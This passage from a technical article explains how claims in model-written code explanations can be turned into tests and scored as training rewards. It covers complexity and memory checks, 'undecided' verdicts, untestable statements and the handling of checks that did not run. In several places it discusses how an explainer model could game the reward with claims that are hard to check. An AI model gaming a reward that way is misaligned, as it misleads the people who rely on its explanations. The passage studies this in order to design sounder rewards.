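    rising = list(range(n))
    shuffled = random.Random(0).sample(rising, n)
    counts = []
    for order in (rising, rising[::-1], shuffled):
        xs = [Counted(v) for v in order]
        Counted.calls = 0
        top_k(xs, k)
        counts.append(Counted.calls)
    return max(counts)
```

Python's sorting function compares items with `<`, so each comparison adds one to the counter. With n = 100,000, the results should look like this:

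| k | Claimed work, n log₂ k | Comparisons by `top_k` |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 332,000 | About 1.5 million |
| 100 | 664,000 | The same |
| 1,000 | 997,000 | The same |
| 10,000 | 1,329,000 | The same |

The claimed work quadruples, but the count doesn't change, because `top_k` sorts the list before it uses k. This shows that n log k is not a tight description, but not yet that it is too low, since a function that always took n steps would also give a flat count.

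A second series settles that by fixing k at 10 and increasing n. If the claim is right, the number of comparisons per item should stay the same. For `top_k` on shuffled lists, it rises from about 12 at n = 10,000 to about 19 at n = 1 million. The rise is easy to see because comparison counts have no timing noise. The search of the code's structure already settled whether it contains a heap, and neither series depends on the answer.

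The check tries three orders because different algorithms have different worst cases. Python's sorting function makes only n − 1 comparisons on a list that is already in order. A check that used only ordered lists would find linear growth, so claim 7 would pass. But for a version that uses a heap, a rising list is the worst case, because every new item displaces one in the heap. On a shuffled list, most items are too small to enter the heap and need only one comparison.

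Trying several orders may still miss the worst case. Chambon and colleagues give the example of adding whole numbers to a Python set, which normally takes linear time overall. Someone who knows how Python stores the numbers can choose ones that collide and make the time quadratic, but a random generator will almost never produce them.

### How BigO(Bench) infers complexity

BigO(Bench) automates this kind of measurement for Python. Chambon and colleagues used it to label about 1.2 million solutions to 3,105 programming problems with their time and space complexity, meaning how their running time and memory use grow with input size.

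The program starts from an example input and enlarges it up to about 3,000 times. It grows each argument while holding the others fixed, then grows them together, which helps it distinguish n + m from n × m. It runs the code in isolation, measures time and peak memory ten times at each size, and normally keeps the lowest time. It then fits a fixed set of curves, favoring simpler ones, and combines the results from the different ways of growing the input.

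The labels matched a human's judgement for 84% of 125 time samples and 82% of 125 space samples. When Chambon and colleagues ran the program repeatedly on the same solutions, its running-time labels were consistent 91.9% of the time and its memory labels 89.1%. In a separate test, they measured 12,800 model-written solutions three times each. The second most common disagreement, between O(n) and O(n log n), occurred only 114 times. The same distinction makes `top_k` hard to time when k is fixed.

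The range of input sizes matters far more than the number of repeats. Measuring each size once over the full range reproduced 96.6% of the released time labels. Measuring each size ten times but enlarging the input only 32-fold took about as much computation and reproduced 44.4%. The first measurement includes start-up overhead, and leaving it uncorrected lowered agreement by 39.6 percentage points.

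Measured running time sometimes differs from what a human reader expects because of how Python runs the code. Adding characters to a string one at a time looks quadratic, because each addition seems to copy the whole string. But the standard Python interpreter can usually extend the string in place, so the loop takes linear time. If another variable still refers to the old string, the loop becomes quadratic again. A claim that the loop is quadratic might therefore match a textbook reading of the code and still fail the test, so the check should specify which interpreter it uses.

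### Claims about memory

If an explanation says that `top_k` keeps a heap of k items, it might add that the function needs only O(k) extra memory. This would be false, because `sorted` creates a second list of n items. Python's `tracemalloc` module can measure the peak:

```python
import tracemalloc

def extra_memory(n, k):
    xs = list(range(n))
    tracemalloc.start()
    top_k(xs, k)
    peak = tracemalloc.get_traced_memory()[1]
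    tracemalloc.stop()
    return peak
```

With k fixed at 10, the claimed memory use stays constant as n grows from 10,000 to 1 million. The actual peak rises from roughly 80 kilobytes to 8 megabytes, because a list uses eight bytes per item on an ordinary 64-bit computer. This increase of about 100-fold is too large for any plausible measurement noise to hide.

Which memory to count is less obvious. The check above starts measuring after it creates `xs`, so it counts the returned list but not the input. BigO(Bench) also excludes the input, but counts printed output. The translator needs to choose such a convention in advance, or a true claim can fail because the check counts different memory from what the explainer meant. `tracemalloc` can also miss memory that outside libraries allocate for themselves.

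### What models can predict without running the code

Chambon and colleagues also asked models to read existing solutions and name their complexity. They used two scores because many problems in the test have solutions in several complexity classes. The ordinary score is the average accuracy across classes. The strict score gives credit for a problem only if the model is right about a solution from every class.

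*CWM* (2025) adds strict scores for CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta trained partly on records of running programs.

| Model | Time, ordinary | Time, strict | Space, ordinary | Space, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering O(n) | 39.5% | 0% | 45.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 33.1% | 43.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 64.2% | 41.4% | 44.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.3% | 39.0% | 47.7% | 15.1% |
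| CWM | Not reported | 41.3% | Not reported | 12.3% |

The models did barely better on memory than always answering O(n) would. Part of the apparent error comes from the labels, perhaps one in six of which is wrong. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably score higher.

Reading code can work better than running it for some questions that no finite run can settle, such as whether a program always finishes. A run that hasn't finished might still do so later, and nobody can try every input. *CWM* also describes a test in which models judge whether each of 230 small Python programs always finishes. CWM and Qwen3 32B each scored about 94% when they reasoned before answering.

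Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Without Running*, asked models for exact amounts of work instead of growth rates. They gave the models the source code and settings of 577 kernels, which are functions that run on a graphics processor, and asked how many arithmetic operations each would perform on decimal numbers in single precision and in the more exact double precision. A profiler, which records what the hardware does, supplied the correct counts.

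On the 204 kernels whose operations are all visible in the source code, GPT-5 mini always identified which floating-point formats the kernel used, and its operation counts were almost exact. GPT-5 mini and o3-mini also did well on most of the harder kernels that used only one format. They failed on kernels that used both single and double precision, where their single-precision counts were wrong by a factor of about 3 million on average. Nearly all of these kernels divided double-precision numbers, which the graphics processor does partly with single-precision operations that don't appear in the source code. The models usually answered that there were no single-precision operations.

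The comparisons in `top_k` are similarly hidden inside `sorted`. A model can use knowledge of the sorting algorithm to predict their number, but running the code gives the count even if the translator lacks that knowledge.

### When to return "undecided"

A check on growth needs a third verdict besides pass and fail. Singh, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SwiftSolve*, describe a system that writes programs, times them and repairs slow ones. It treats a timing curve as ambiguous if any of these conditions holds:

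- A straight line on logarithmic axes explains less than 70% of the variation.
- The slope lies near the boundary between two classes, for example from 1.3 to 1.7.
- The times both rise and fall by more than 10% between sizes.
- The largest input is less than ten times the size of the smallest.
- The slope is implausible (below −0.5 or above 10).

In ambiguous cases, the system asks GPT-4.1 to choose a class. A reward should label these cases "undecided" instead, because the model's guess is not a measurement.

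These conditions would not protect against the mistake in claim 7. A slope of 1.09 counts as unambiguous, and the system would label `top_k` as O(n). With k fixed, O(n log k) is also linear in n, so the false claim would pass.

A safer rule is to first try the check on two functions whose growth is known. For claim 7, these could be the heap-based `heapq.nlargest` and a function that sorts the whole list. If the check can't reliably tell them apart, it should return "undecided" for `top_k` too. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) applies similar reasoning to speed tests: if a test doesn't reliably show that a known faster program beats the baseline, it may miss improvements in other programs.

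If the check does tell them apart, the verdict depends on the growth it finds:

| Measured growth | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Clearly faster than claimed, on any family of valid inputs | Fail |
| Fits the claim clearly better than the alternatives, on inputs chosen to include the likely worst case | Pass |
| Fits the claim and an alternative about equally well | Undecided |
| Slower than claimed | Undecided, because the inputs may have missed the worst case |

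"Undecided" should not count as a pass, because an explainer could then gain reward by making claims that are hard to check. Timings with k = 10 may well fit both curves and leave claim 7 undecided. But the comparison counts clearly grow faster than n log k, so the claim fails.

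## Statements about code that resist translation into tests

Claim 8, that `top_k` handles edge cases gracefully, still has no test. A statement can be hard or impossible to test for three reasons. The program may behave the same whether the statement is true or false, so no test could settle it. A test could settle it but be impractical. Or the statement may be ambiguous, so several different tests fit it.

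| Kind of statement | Example | Why it resists | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent or design reason | "It sorts because the author expected short lists" | No test could settle it | Ask the author or search the project's history |
| Vague praise | "Handles edge cases gracefully" | Ambiguous | Require a specific restatement |
| "Never" | "Never returns more than k items" | Tests can refute it but rarely prove it | Property-based test or proof |
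| "Eventually" | "The server answers every request" | No finite test could settle it | Add a deadline, or prove it |
| Thread safety | "Several threads can use this object at once" | Too costly to try every order of events | Control the order in which threads run |
| Security | "The error message reveals nothing about the password" | Too costly to try every secret | Compare runs that differ only in the secret |
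| Cause | "The result is wrong because the list contains NaN" | Watching the program can't settle it | Change the supposed cause and run again |
| Hidden behaviour | "The payment company's server retries three times" | No test from outside could settle it | Logs or source code from the server's owner |
| Future changes | "New output formats will be easy to add" | Too costly | Make one such change |

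### Intent and design reasons

The code of `top_k` shows that it sorts the whole list, but not why. The project's history may contain the reason. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind 63 commits (recorded code changes) in five Java projects. They read the commit messages, code comments, pull requests and issues (reports of problems or requests).

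Researchers found the goal of the change for 61 commits, the need behind it for 34, the alternatives developers had considered for 9, and design constraints for none. For 24 of the 34 commits with a documented need, the need appeared only outside the commit message. In OkHttp, a library for web requests, one message gave only the goal, "Dropping ALPN support", while the linked issues described the crashes that led to the decision.

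If a search finds no reason, the claim should stay undecided. The developers of the other 29 commits presumably had a need too, but nobody wrote it down.

Asking the author is more direct, but takes a person's time. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, studied about 200 bugs from each of two models. Of the bugs that a person could recognise from a plain-English description of the program, 44% to 47% arose because the prompt had left something unspecified, so only the user could say what the program should have done. Their system marks suspicious lines in the description and asks the user a specific question about each. For `top_k`, a good question would be how long the author expected the lists to be. If asked only whether the explainer's reason is correct, the author might agree with a plausible guess.

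### Ambiguous statements

Suppose the explanation included the claim that `top_k` "ignores duplicates". This could mean that the function gives duplicates no special treatment, or that it leaves them out:

```python
assert top_k([5, 5, 3], 2) == [5, 5]  # no special treatment
assert top_k([5, 5, 3], 2) == [5, 3]  # leaves them out
```

The first test passes and the second fails, so the verdict depends on which one the translator writes. With `[5, 4, 3]`, both readings give `[5, 4]`, so a test on that input would not reveal the ambiguity.

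*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a similar example, in which removing duplicates from `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` could produce `[1, 2, 3, 4]` or `[1, 3, 4]`. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that writes several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they differ, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of model-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

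The same method could work for explanations. The translator writes several checks for each claim and looks for an input on which they give different results. If it finds one, the explainer rewords the claim. The translator shouldn't just keep whichever reading passes, because ambiguous claims would then pass more easily than clear ones.

Comparing checks is probably more reliable than asking a model whether a sentence is ambiguous. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that models flagged many clear programming requirements as ambiguous, and often couldn't locate or resolve the ambiguity in unclear ones. But two checks can also disagree because one is faulty, so someone has to read both.

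Some unclear claims should still pass or fail rather than be marked "undecided". *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), which covers translations of mathematics into Lean, uses the label "not decidable" only when reasonable readings lead to different verdicts. A definite error makes the whole translation unfaithful, even if another part is ambiguous. By the same rule, an unclear claim about code should fail if it is false on every reasonable reading.

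Vague praise could be translated into so many different tests that comparing them is pointless, so the explainer has to be more specific. Claim 8 could become "returns an empty list if `xs` is empty or `k` is zero", which two calls confirm. The explainer should write the new wording, and it should replace the old sentence in the text that people read. If the translator chose the edge cases, it might test only these two and miss `top_k([3, None], 1)`, which raises a `TypeError`.

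### "Never" and "eventually"

A claim that something bad never happens, such as "never returns more than k items", is a safety claim. One run can refute it, but passing runs prove it only if they cover every case, as they could for a function whose only input is an integer from 0 to 255.

A claim that something good eventually happens, such as "this program always finishes", is a liveness claim. A run that finishes confirms the claim for one input, but an unfinished run normally doesn't refute it, because the program might still finish. An unfinished run does refute the claim if the program returns to exactly the same state with no new input or randomness, because it will then repeat itself forever.

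In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each of 2,328 C programs always finishes. For programs that might not finish, the models also had to describe an endless path through the program, which a separate tool checked. GPT-5 was very good at identifying these programs, but only 41% of its correct answers came with a valid path, so a correct verdict is much easier to get from a model than evidence for it. Newer models may do better.

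Adding a deadline turns a liveness claim into a safety claim. For example, "`top_k` finishes" becomes "`top_k` finishes within two seconds on any list of up to a million integers". One slow run on a specified computer can refute the second claim.

Rice's theorem, from 1951, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. A tool that checks behaviour in arbitrary programs must therefore sometimes answer "undecided", give a wrong answer, or run forever. Particular programs can still be easy to check. For example, `top_k` finishes on a list of integers because sorting a finite list takes a finite number of steps. The theorem also doesn't apply to the text of a program, so a search for a call to `sorted` always gives an answer.

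### Thread safety and security

When several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) share data, the result can depend on the order of their steps. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes a crash in Firefox's JavaScript engine. One thread removed the last block of code from a shared list, but paused before it recorded that the list was empty. Another thread then added a block and recorded that the list was not empty. When the first thread resumed, it overwrote this record and marked the list as empty, so a later memory access skipped a safety check. The crash required the second thread to act during a gap of one statement, which would rarely happen in an ordinary test.

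Tools can force a program's threads to run in a particular order. *Fray* (2025), which does this for Java programs, found 18 real bugs in mature projects. These bugs could make 371 existing tests fail under particular thread orders.

REINS has a language model suggest a possible bug and plan the order of the few events needed to trigger it. A scheduler then tries to enforce that order. If the order never occurs, the model revises the plan. If it occurs without the expected failure, the model may revise the suspected bug. REINS labels a suspected bug "refuted" only when evidence shows that it isn't a bug, and "uncertain" when attempts neither triggered it nor ruled it out. A claim of thread safety needs a similar distinction, because failing to find a bug doesn't show that there is none. REINS detects only visible failures, such as crashes, so it would miss a wrong result from a program that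 ends normally.

Testing some security claims requires comparing runs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) explains that some security policies describe sets of executions, not single ones. For example, one login message isn't enough to check the claim that the message doesn't depend on the stored password. A test can run the login twice with the same typed input but different stored passwords, neither of which matches the input, and compare the messages. If the program is otherwise deterministic, any difference refutes the claim. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes the equivalent for formal verification, in which a tool analyses two copies of the system as one larger system.

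A security claim must also specify what an attacker can observe. Two identical messages may take different times to appear, which could reveal something to an attacker who measures the delay. "The login is secure" doesn't specify whether the attacker can do this, so it is ambiguous as well as hard to test.

### Causes

An explanation might claim that `top_k([1.0, nan, 2.0], 1)` wrongly returns `[1.0]` because the list contains NaN. Seeing NaN and a wrong result together is not enough, since something else about the list could be responsible. The check has to change the supposed cause and keep everything else the same:

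```python
nan = float("nan")
assert top_k([1.0, nan, 2.0], 1) == [1.0]  # the wrong result
assert top_k([1.0, 0.0, 2.0], 1) == [2.0]  # NaN replaced
assert top_k([1.5, nan, 2.0], 1) == [1.5]  # another item replaced
```

Replacing NaN corrects the result, but replacing 1.0 with 1.5 doesn't. This supports the claim for this list only. `top_k([2.0, nan, 1.0], 1)` correctly returns `[2.0]`, so NaN doesn't always give a wrong result, and the order of the items matters too.

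*Causal Testing* (2018) automates the search for such pairs. It makes small changes to a failing input until it finds a very similar one that passes, then shows developers both. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) has a model state a hypothesis about a bug, predict what a debugger will show, and run the experiment. The hypothesis is then supported or rejected, or left undecided if the experiment itself failed.

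When a program's behaviour is partly random, the check has to compare rates. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this for explanations of language models' behaviour. Each claim is that a particular edit to the prompt changes how often the model does something. The benchmark counts the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. It leaves out results in between, where the answer would be less clear.

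### Hidden behaviour and future changes

A claim about code that runs on someone else's server isn't testable if the code has no effects that reach the caller. Logs from the server's owner could settle the claim. The server's documentation is weaker evidence, because it may be wrong too.

Claims about how easy code will be to change are usually testable, but the test is an experiment with people. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested with 151 participants whether code written with AI assistants is harder for other developers to extend, and detected no significant difference in completion time or code quality. Nobody could run such an experiment for each sentence of an explanation. A more practical substitute is to test a claim about one specific change. For example, "`top_k` is easy to extend" could become "adding a `key` parameter requires changing two lines". A model can make that change, and tests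 can confirm that the new version works.

### How many statements drop out

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows how many statements are lost when researchers turn ordinary comments about code into tests. Its benchmark, c-CRAB, started with 1,313 comments that people wrote while reviewing pull requests.

| Stage | Comments left | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
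| Original comments | 1,313 | |
| GPT-5.2 filters the comments | 595 | No specific problem that a test could verify, as in questions, thanks and praise |
| The researchers make each program runnable | 595 | None removed |
| GPT-5.2 writes the tests | 481 | No test failed on the old code and passed on the corrected code within three attempts |
| A coding agent fixes the code using the comment | 234 | The agent's changes did not pass the test |

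The first filter removed 55% of the comments. The last filter concerns the benchmark's purpose more than testability. It keeps only problems that an agent can fix, because the benchmark scores review tools by whether their comments help the agent do so. About 37% of the original comments had a working test before that filter, and 18% remained after it.

Of the benchmark's final 234 tests, 42 run the code under review. The other 192, or 82%, inspect its source. In one case, a reviewer wanted a database field that could hold text of any length and suggested the type `TextField`. The test looks for `TextField` in the source, so it would reject a different solution that worked equally well. Two of the researchers checked whether the test captured the reviewer's comment in 50 of the benchmark's instances, and they agreed on 84% of them. The disagreements involved tests that covered only part of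 the comment or fitted one solution too closely.

Explanations probably contain fewer statements that can't be turned into tests than review comments do, because review comments include questions and requests. In Leith's study of a coding agent's responses, intentions and opinions made up less than 8% of the components. In the `top_k` explanation, one claim in eight has no test.

### Arguments that mix formal and informal claims

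An untestable statement may still have testable parts. *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) proposes that a model should justify its code with a tree of claims, starting with the claim that the program meets the user's needs. The model divides each claim into smaller ones that would together imply it, until each remaining claim is specific enough to check directly. Some of the remaining claims are formal statements, while others contain terms that the system leaves undefined, such as "accusatory".

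The system then uses a logic solver to check whether the smaller claims in the tree imply the larger one, and program analysis to check individual claims where possible. It gives everything else to the user as a checklist. If every item is true, the claim at the top of the tree must also be true.

In one example, a program looks for signs of money laundering in bank accounts and gives reasons for its decisions. The user requires the reasons to be neither speculative nor accusatory, which no program analysis can judge directly. The model splits this requirement into two claims, that the program can produce only seven particular phrases and that none of them is speculative or accusatory. Program analysis can verify the first claim, so the user only has to read the seven phrases to check the second.

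Users need to read the checklist carefully. In the example, the user asked for a whole-number score, but the formal version allows any real number, and the sample program returns a score with up to two decimal places. The checklist includes the step from the user's wording to the formal version, so the user could notice the change, but no tool would report it. Murphy and colleagues describe work in progress and don't test whether users find such mistakes.

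Claim 8 could have a similar tree. Tests would check what `top_k` does with an empty list, a `k` of zero and a negative `k`. A person would decide whether these are the edge cases that matter and whether `top_k` handles them gracefully.

### Scoring the claims that remain

Some claims will still have no verdict, and the reward has to treat them somehow. With five true claims, two false ones and the vague claim 8, the choice changes the score for `top_k`:

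| Treatment of claim 8 | Score |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Penalise it as if it had failed | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Send it to a judge | 0.75 if the judge accepts it, 0.63 if not |
| Send it to a proof tool | No verdict, because "gracefully" has no formal meaning |

Leaving untested claims out of the score keeps guesses out of the reward and lets the explainer include useful design reasons without penalty. But false untested claims also go unpenalized, which may encourage the explainer to make claims that can't be tested. An explanation with no testable claims would have no score.

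A penalty encourages specific statements, but it also discourages true and useful ones. In the c-CRAB study, comments from four review tools led to fixes that passed only 20% to 32% of the tests. Yet researchers who read 92 of the tools' comments judged 84% of them useful, so the tests missed many useful comments. A full penalty would also be the same for an unproven design reason as for the invented heap. The competition that supplied the programs for Sultan and colleagues avoids this by giving "unknown" 0 points, a correct answer 1 or 2, and a wrong answer −16 or −32. A reward could likewise penalize false claims much more than untested ones.

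A model judge can give a verdict on almost any sentence, including one about why code was designed a certain way, but it may reward persuasive writing. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) notes that model judges come close to human judgement on translations between programming languages, but less so on code summaries, which are more like explanations. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), two small models became much less accurate when small additions to the prompt, such as cues about authority or length, favoured the wrong answer.

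Asking a model to judge the same claim several times can remove some random errors. Sultan and colleagues accepted a model's verdict only if ten answers agreed, and otherwise recorded "unknown". This raised the competition score of Qwen3 32B from 225 to 2,895, though 23% of its verdicts became "unknown". Agreement wouldn't help if the same bias affected all ten answers. For claims about intent, it would probably help more to give the model evidence, such as issues from the project's history.

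A proof tool can settle a "never" claim for every input, and the cost has fallen sharply. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 statements about 1,007 Rust programs. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, which is cheap enough for an important claim but would add up to a large expense if applied to every claim in millions of training explanations.

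Harder statements still often go unproved. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proved or refuted nearly every problem in several established collections. It proved 52.7% of 2,000 new statements about Rust programs, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Some of the rest may be false, but a statement that is neither proved nor refuted gives the explainer no reward signal. The system also excludes common features such as hash tables, and a Python function like `top_k` would first need a formal model.

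The larger difficulty is that a proof applies only to the formal statement, which may not mean the same as the sentence in the explanation. The programs in VeriContest came with specifications that experts had reviewed. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 48% of the time when it had to write these specifications from English descriptions. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a sorting specification that requires only an ordered result. A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies it. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether requirements matched formal specifications in the language Dafny, it rejected 20% of the correct matches and missed a quarter of the mismatches that came from an altered requirement.

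How best to handle a claim depends on why it is hard to turn into a test. An ambiguous claim can go back to the explainer for rewording, and receive no reward if it stays ambiguous. For claims that take a lot of time or computation to test, a random sample can be checked with a proof tool or a long experiment. If one such claim in ten is checked, giving its result ten times the weight keeps the average reward the same as if all were checked, though individual rewards vary more. Claims about intent can go to a judge that has the project's history, with a small weight because no later test will correct the judge's mistakes.

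## Running the tests and combining the results into a score

A check can end in four ways, and the reward needs to keep them apart.

| Outcome | What happened | Example for `top_k` |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The check tested the claim and found nothing against it | A call with `k = -1` raises `ValueError` |
| Fail | The check tested the claim and contradicted it | A search of the code finds no heap |
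| Did not run | The check stopped before it could test the claim | The script misspells `top_k` |
| Undecided | The check finished, but its evidence doesn't settle the claim | Timings fit both n log k and n log n |

Python exits with code 1 after any uncaught error, whether the claim is false or the script contains a typing mistake. Each check therefore needs exit codes of its own:

```python
import subprocess, sys

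OUTCOMES = {10: "pass", 11: "fail", 12: "undecided"}

def run_check(path):
    try:
        done = subprocess.run([sys.executable, path], timeout=10)
    except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
        return "did not run"
    return OUTCOMES.get(done.returncode, "did not run")
```

The template for each check exits with code 10, 11 or 12. Any other exit code counts as "did not run", including the 0 that Python normally returns when a script stops early without testing anything.

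Each check runs in its own process, so data that one check leaves in memory can't affect the next. A separate process can still delete files or use the network, so programs from unknown sources should run in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, recommends packaging in advance everything that grading needs, so that grading doesn't require network access.

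The 10-second limit matches the one in *Code-A1* (2026), where one model learns to write code and another learns to write tests. When the service that runs the code fails, Code-A1 tries up to five times and waits 60 seconds between attempts.

A test can time out because the program never finishes or because the machine is slow. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes slow machines causing timeouts during the training of a coding model. Large container files nearly filled the disks, the resulting clean-up slowed the test runs, and some runs timed out and produced wrong rewards. The developers first blamed the training algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. Running a trivial check on the same machine can distinguish the two causes, because a machine running normally would finish it at once.

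Unexpected errors are also ambiguous. If the script hits an error while preparing its inputs, the check did not run. If the function raises an error on valid inputs, that usually contradicts a claim that it returns a result.

### When a check does not run

The `top_k` explanation has seven testable claims, of which five are true, so its correct score is 0.71. One missing result changes the score:

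| Check that did not run | Left out | Counted as a fail | Counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Claim 3, `xs` unchanged (true) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Claim 6, the heap (false) | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

If a missing result counts as a fail, a typing mistake in the check for claim 3 lowers the explainer's score as much as a false statement would. Leaving the claim out is fairer but still changes the score, so the translator should first try to repair the check.

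Published systems differ in how they handle tests that don't compile. Kang and colleagues ignored them. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026), which tests documentation in a similar way, lets a model try three times to repair them. If they still don't compile, the tool reports no mismatch, which has the same effect as a pass.

Missing results distort training more when it compares explanations with one another. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces or discourages each one depending on how far its score is above or below the group's average. Suppose three explanations of `top_k` score 0.71, 0.71 and 0.86, and a machine fails while testing a fourth. If the fourth gets 0, the average is 0.57, and training reinforces the two flawed explanations that scored 0.71. Leaving out the fourth raises the average to 0.76,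 so training discourages them instead.

*iCoder-27B* (2026) reports that, when training a model to write industrial code, scoring every missing result as zero made a broken test system look like a lack of ability. The developers wrote a fixed list of system errors that trigger a retry. If a response still can't be judged, it gets a special value outside the normal score range, and training leaves it out of both the group average and the update. *ClawGym II* (2026) and *SWE-Master* (2026) also exclude runs that fail because of the container. Code-A1 gives these runs a zero instead, which is harmless only if every answer in the group gets zero.

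In iCoder-27B, errors that aren't on the list count against the model, which makes sense because the model wrote the code that failed. An explainer writes neither the program nor the check, so an unfamiliar error should count as "did not run" until someone finds the cause.

### Repeating unstable checks

Some checks give different results on the same program, for example because threads finish in a different order. If the check for a true claim fails at random in 5% of runs, three independent runs will all pass 86% of the time, give mixed results 14% of the time, and all fail about 1 time in 8,000. Counting a check as failed only when all three runs fail would almost eliminate these false failures.

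Rejecting a claim only when all three runs fail would miss real faults. If a program breaks an "always" claim in 30% of runs, all three runs will fail less than 3% of the time. The right rule depends on where the variation comes from. If the program itself behaves differently from run to run, one genuine failure refutes the claim. If the variation comes from the machine or the check, as it often does with timing, conflicting results should count as undecided.

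### The first trial on model-written comments

Kang and colleagues introduced document testing in 2024 and tried it on comments written by language models. They chose 180 public Java methods from open-source projects, favouring methods with long human comments, which gave them a detailed reference for judging the generated comments. StarCoder, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote a comment for every method, 540 in total.

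One researcher compared each model-written comment with the human-written one and the code, and marked it inaccurate if any statement in it was false. A second researcher labelled a subset, and the two agreed on final labels for it after discussion. The first researcher's original labels matched these in 87% of cases. At least half of StarCoder's comments were inaccurate, compared with about a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's.

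They sorted the errors in GPT-3.5's comments into four kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Could a test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | A comment allows every listed compression method, but the developers support only four | Rarely |
| Invented reference | A comment mentions a method called `addOption`, which doesn't exist | Not by running the method, but a lookup could |
| Missing context | A comment says that an object stores its start and end positions, but the object's class has no such fields | Often |
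| Misread code | A comment promises an error where the code returns NaN | Often |

The two kinds that tests can often find were also the more common ones.

Kang and colleagues then tried nine existing ways to detect inaccurate comments, using 141 GPT-3.5 comments with clear labels. Four were designed to find mismatches between comments and code, including two that simply asked GPT-3.5. Another four measured similarity to the human comment or to the code, and the ninth was meant to find wrong answers from chatbots. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. The smallest p-value was 0.16, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

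Their own method used GPT-3.5 again, this time to translate comments into tests. The model rewrote each comment as WHEN/THEN properties and wrote three tests for each. A program then added these to the project's existing tests and ran them.

### Deriving a score from passes and failures

Kang and colleagues didn't assume that every test was correct, only that accurate comments lead to passing tests more often than inaccurate ones. Let p₁ be the chance that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the chance if it is inaccurate. The odds of accuracy are the probability that the comment is accurate divided by the probability that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies these odds by p₁/p₂, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). After n_p passes and n_f failures:

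new odds = old odds × (p₁/p₂)^n_p × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^n_f

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The old odds are the same for every comment, so they don't affect the ranking and can be dropped. Dividing what remains by log(p₁/p₂) gives:

score = n_p − w · n_f, where w = log((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)) / log(p₁/p₂)

The paper prints the ratio for w upside down, but this doesn't affect its results, because Kang and colleagues chose w by trying different values.

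Suppose tests pass 80% of the time for accurate explanations and 60% of the time for inaccurate ones. Then w = log 2 / log 1.33, or about 2.4. An explanation with five passes and two failures scores 5 − 2.4 × 2 = 0.2. These results multiply its odds of being accurate by 1.33⁵ × 0.5², or about 1.05, which raises a 50% probability to 51%.

A more reliable translator would make the same results much stronger evidence. With pass rates of 99% and 80%, w would be about 14, and the five passes and two failures would lower the probability from 50% to less than 1%.

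The formula treats the tests as independent, but three tests of the same property all depend on how the translator interpreted it. If that interpretation is wrong, all three may fail, and the formula then counts one mistake three times.

### Results and failures

Tests passed significantly more often for accurate comments than for inaccurate ones. The difference was clearer for comments that misdescribed what the code does, so Kang and colleagues left the other kinds of error out of the remaining analysis.

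The score's best ROC-AUC was 0.67, with w above 10. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random accurate comment scores higher than a random inaccurate one, so guessing gives 0.5. A high w worked well because one false statement made a comment inaccurate, however many of its other tests passed.

Rejecting comments that scored below one threshold would have removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If a third of all comments were inaccurate, about 27% of those kept would still be inaccurate. The score is therefore a weak filter, though it did better than the nine earlier methods.

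Two examples show how an accurate comment can fail its tests. In one, the variable that should have held a data file's address was left empty, so nearly every test for that comment failed because the file didn't exist. If the script had first checked that the file existed, these tests would have counted as "did not run". In the other, the comment warned that a method was no longer supported and might be removed in a future version. The translator wrongly added the property that calling the method would have no effect, and the test failed because the method still worked.

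### A second version of the program

Kiecker and colleagues reduce such false alarms by also having a model write a new version of the function from its documentation alone. If a test fails on the original but passes on the new version, the test and the new code reflect the same reading of the documentation, so the documentation probably doesn't match the original. If the test fails on both, it is probably wrong. If it passes on the original but fails on the new version, the new code may be wrong, and the tool reports nothing.

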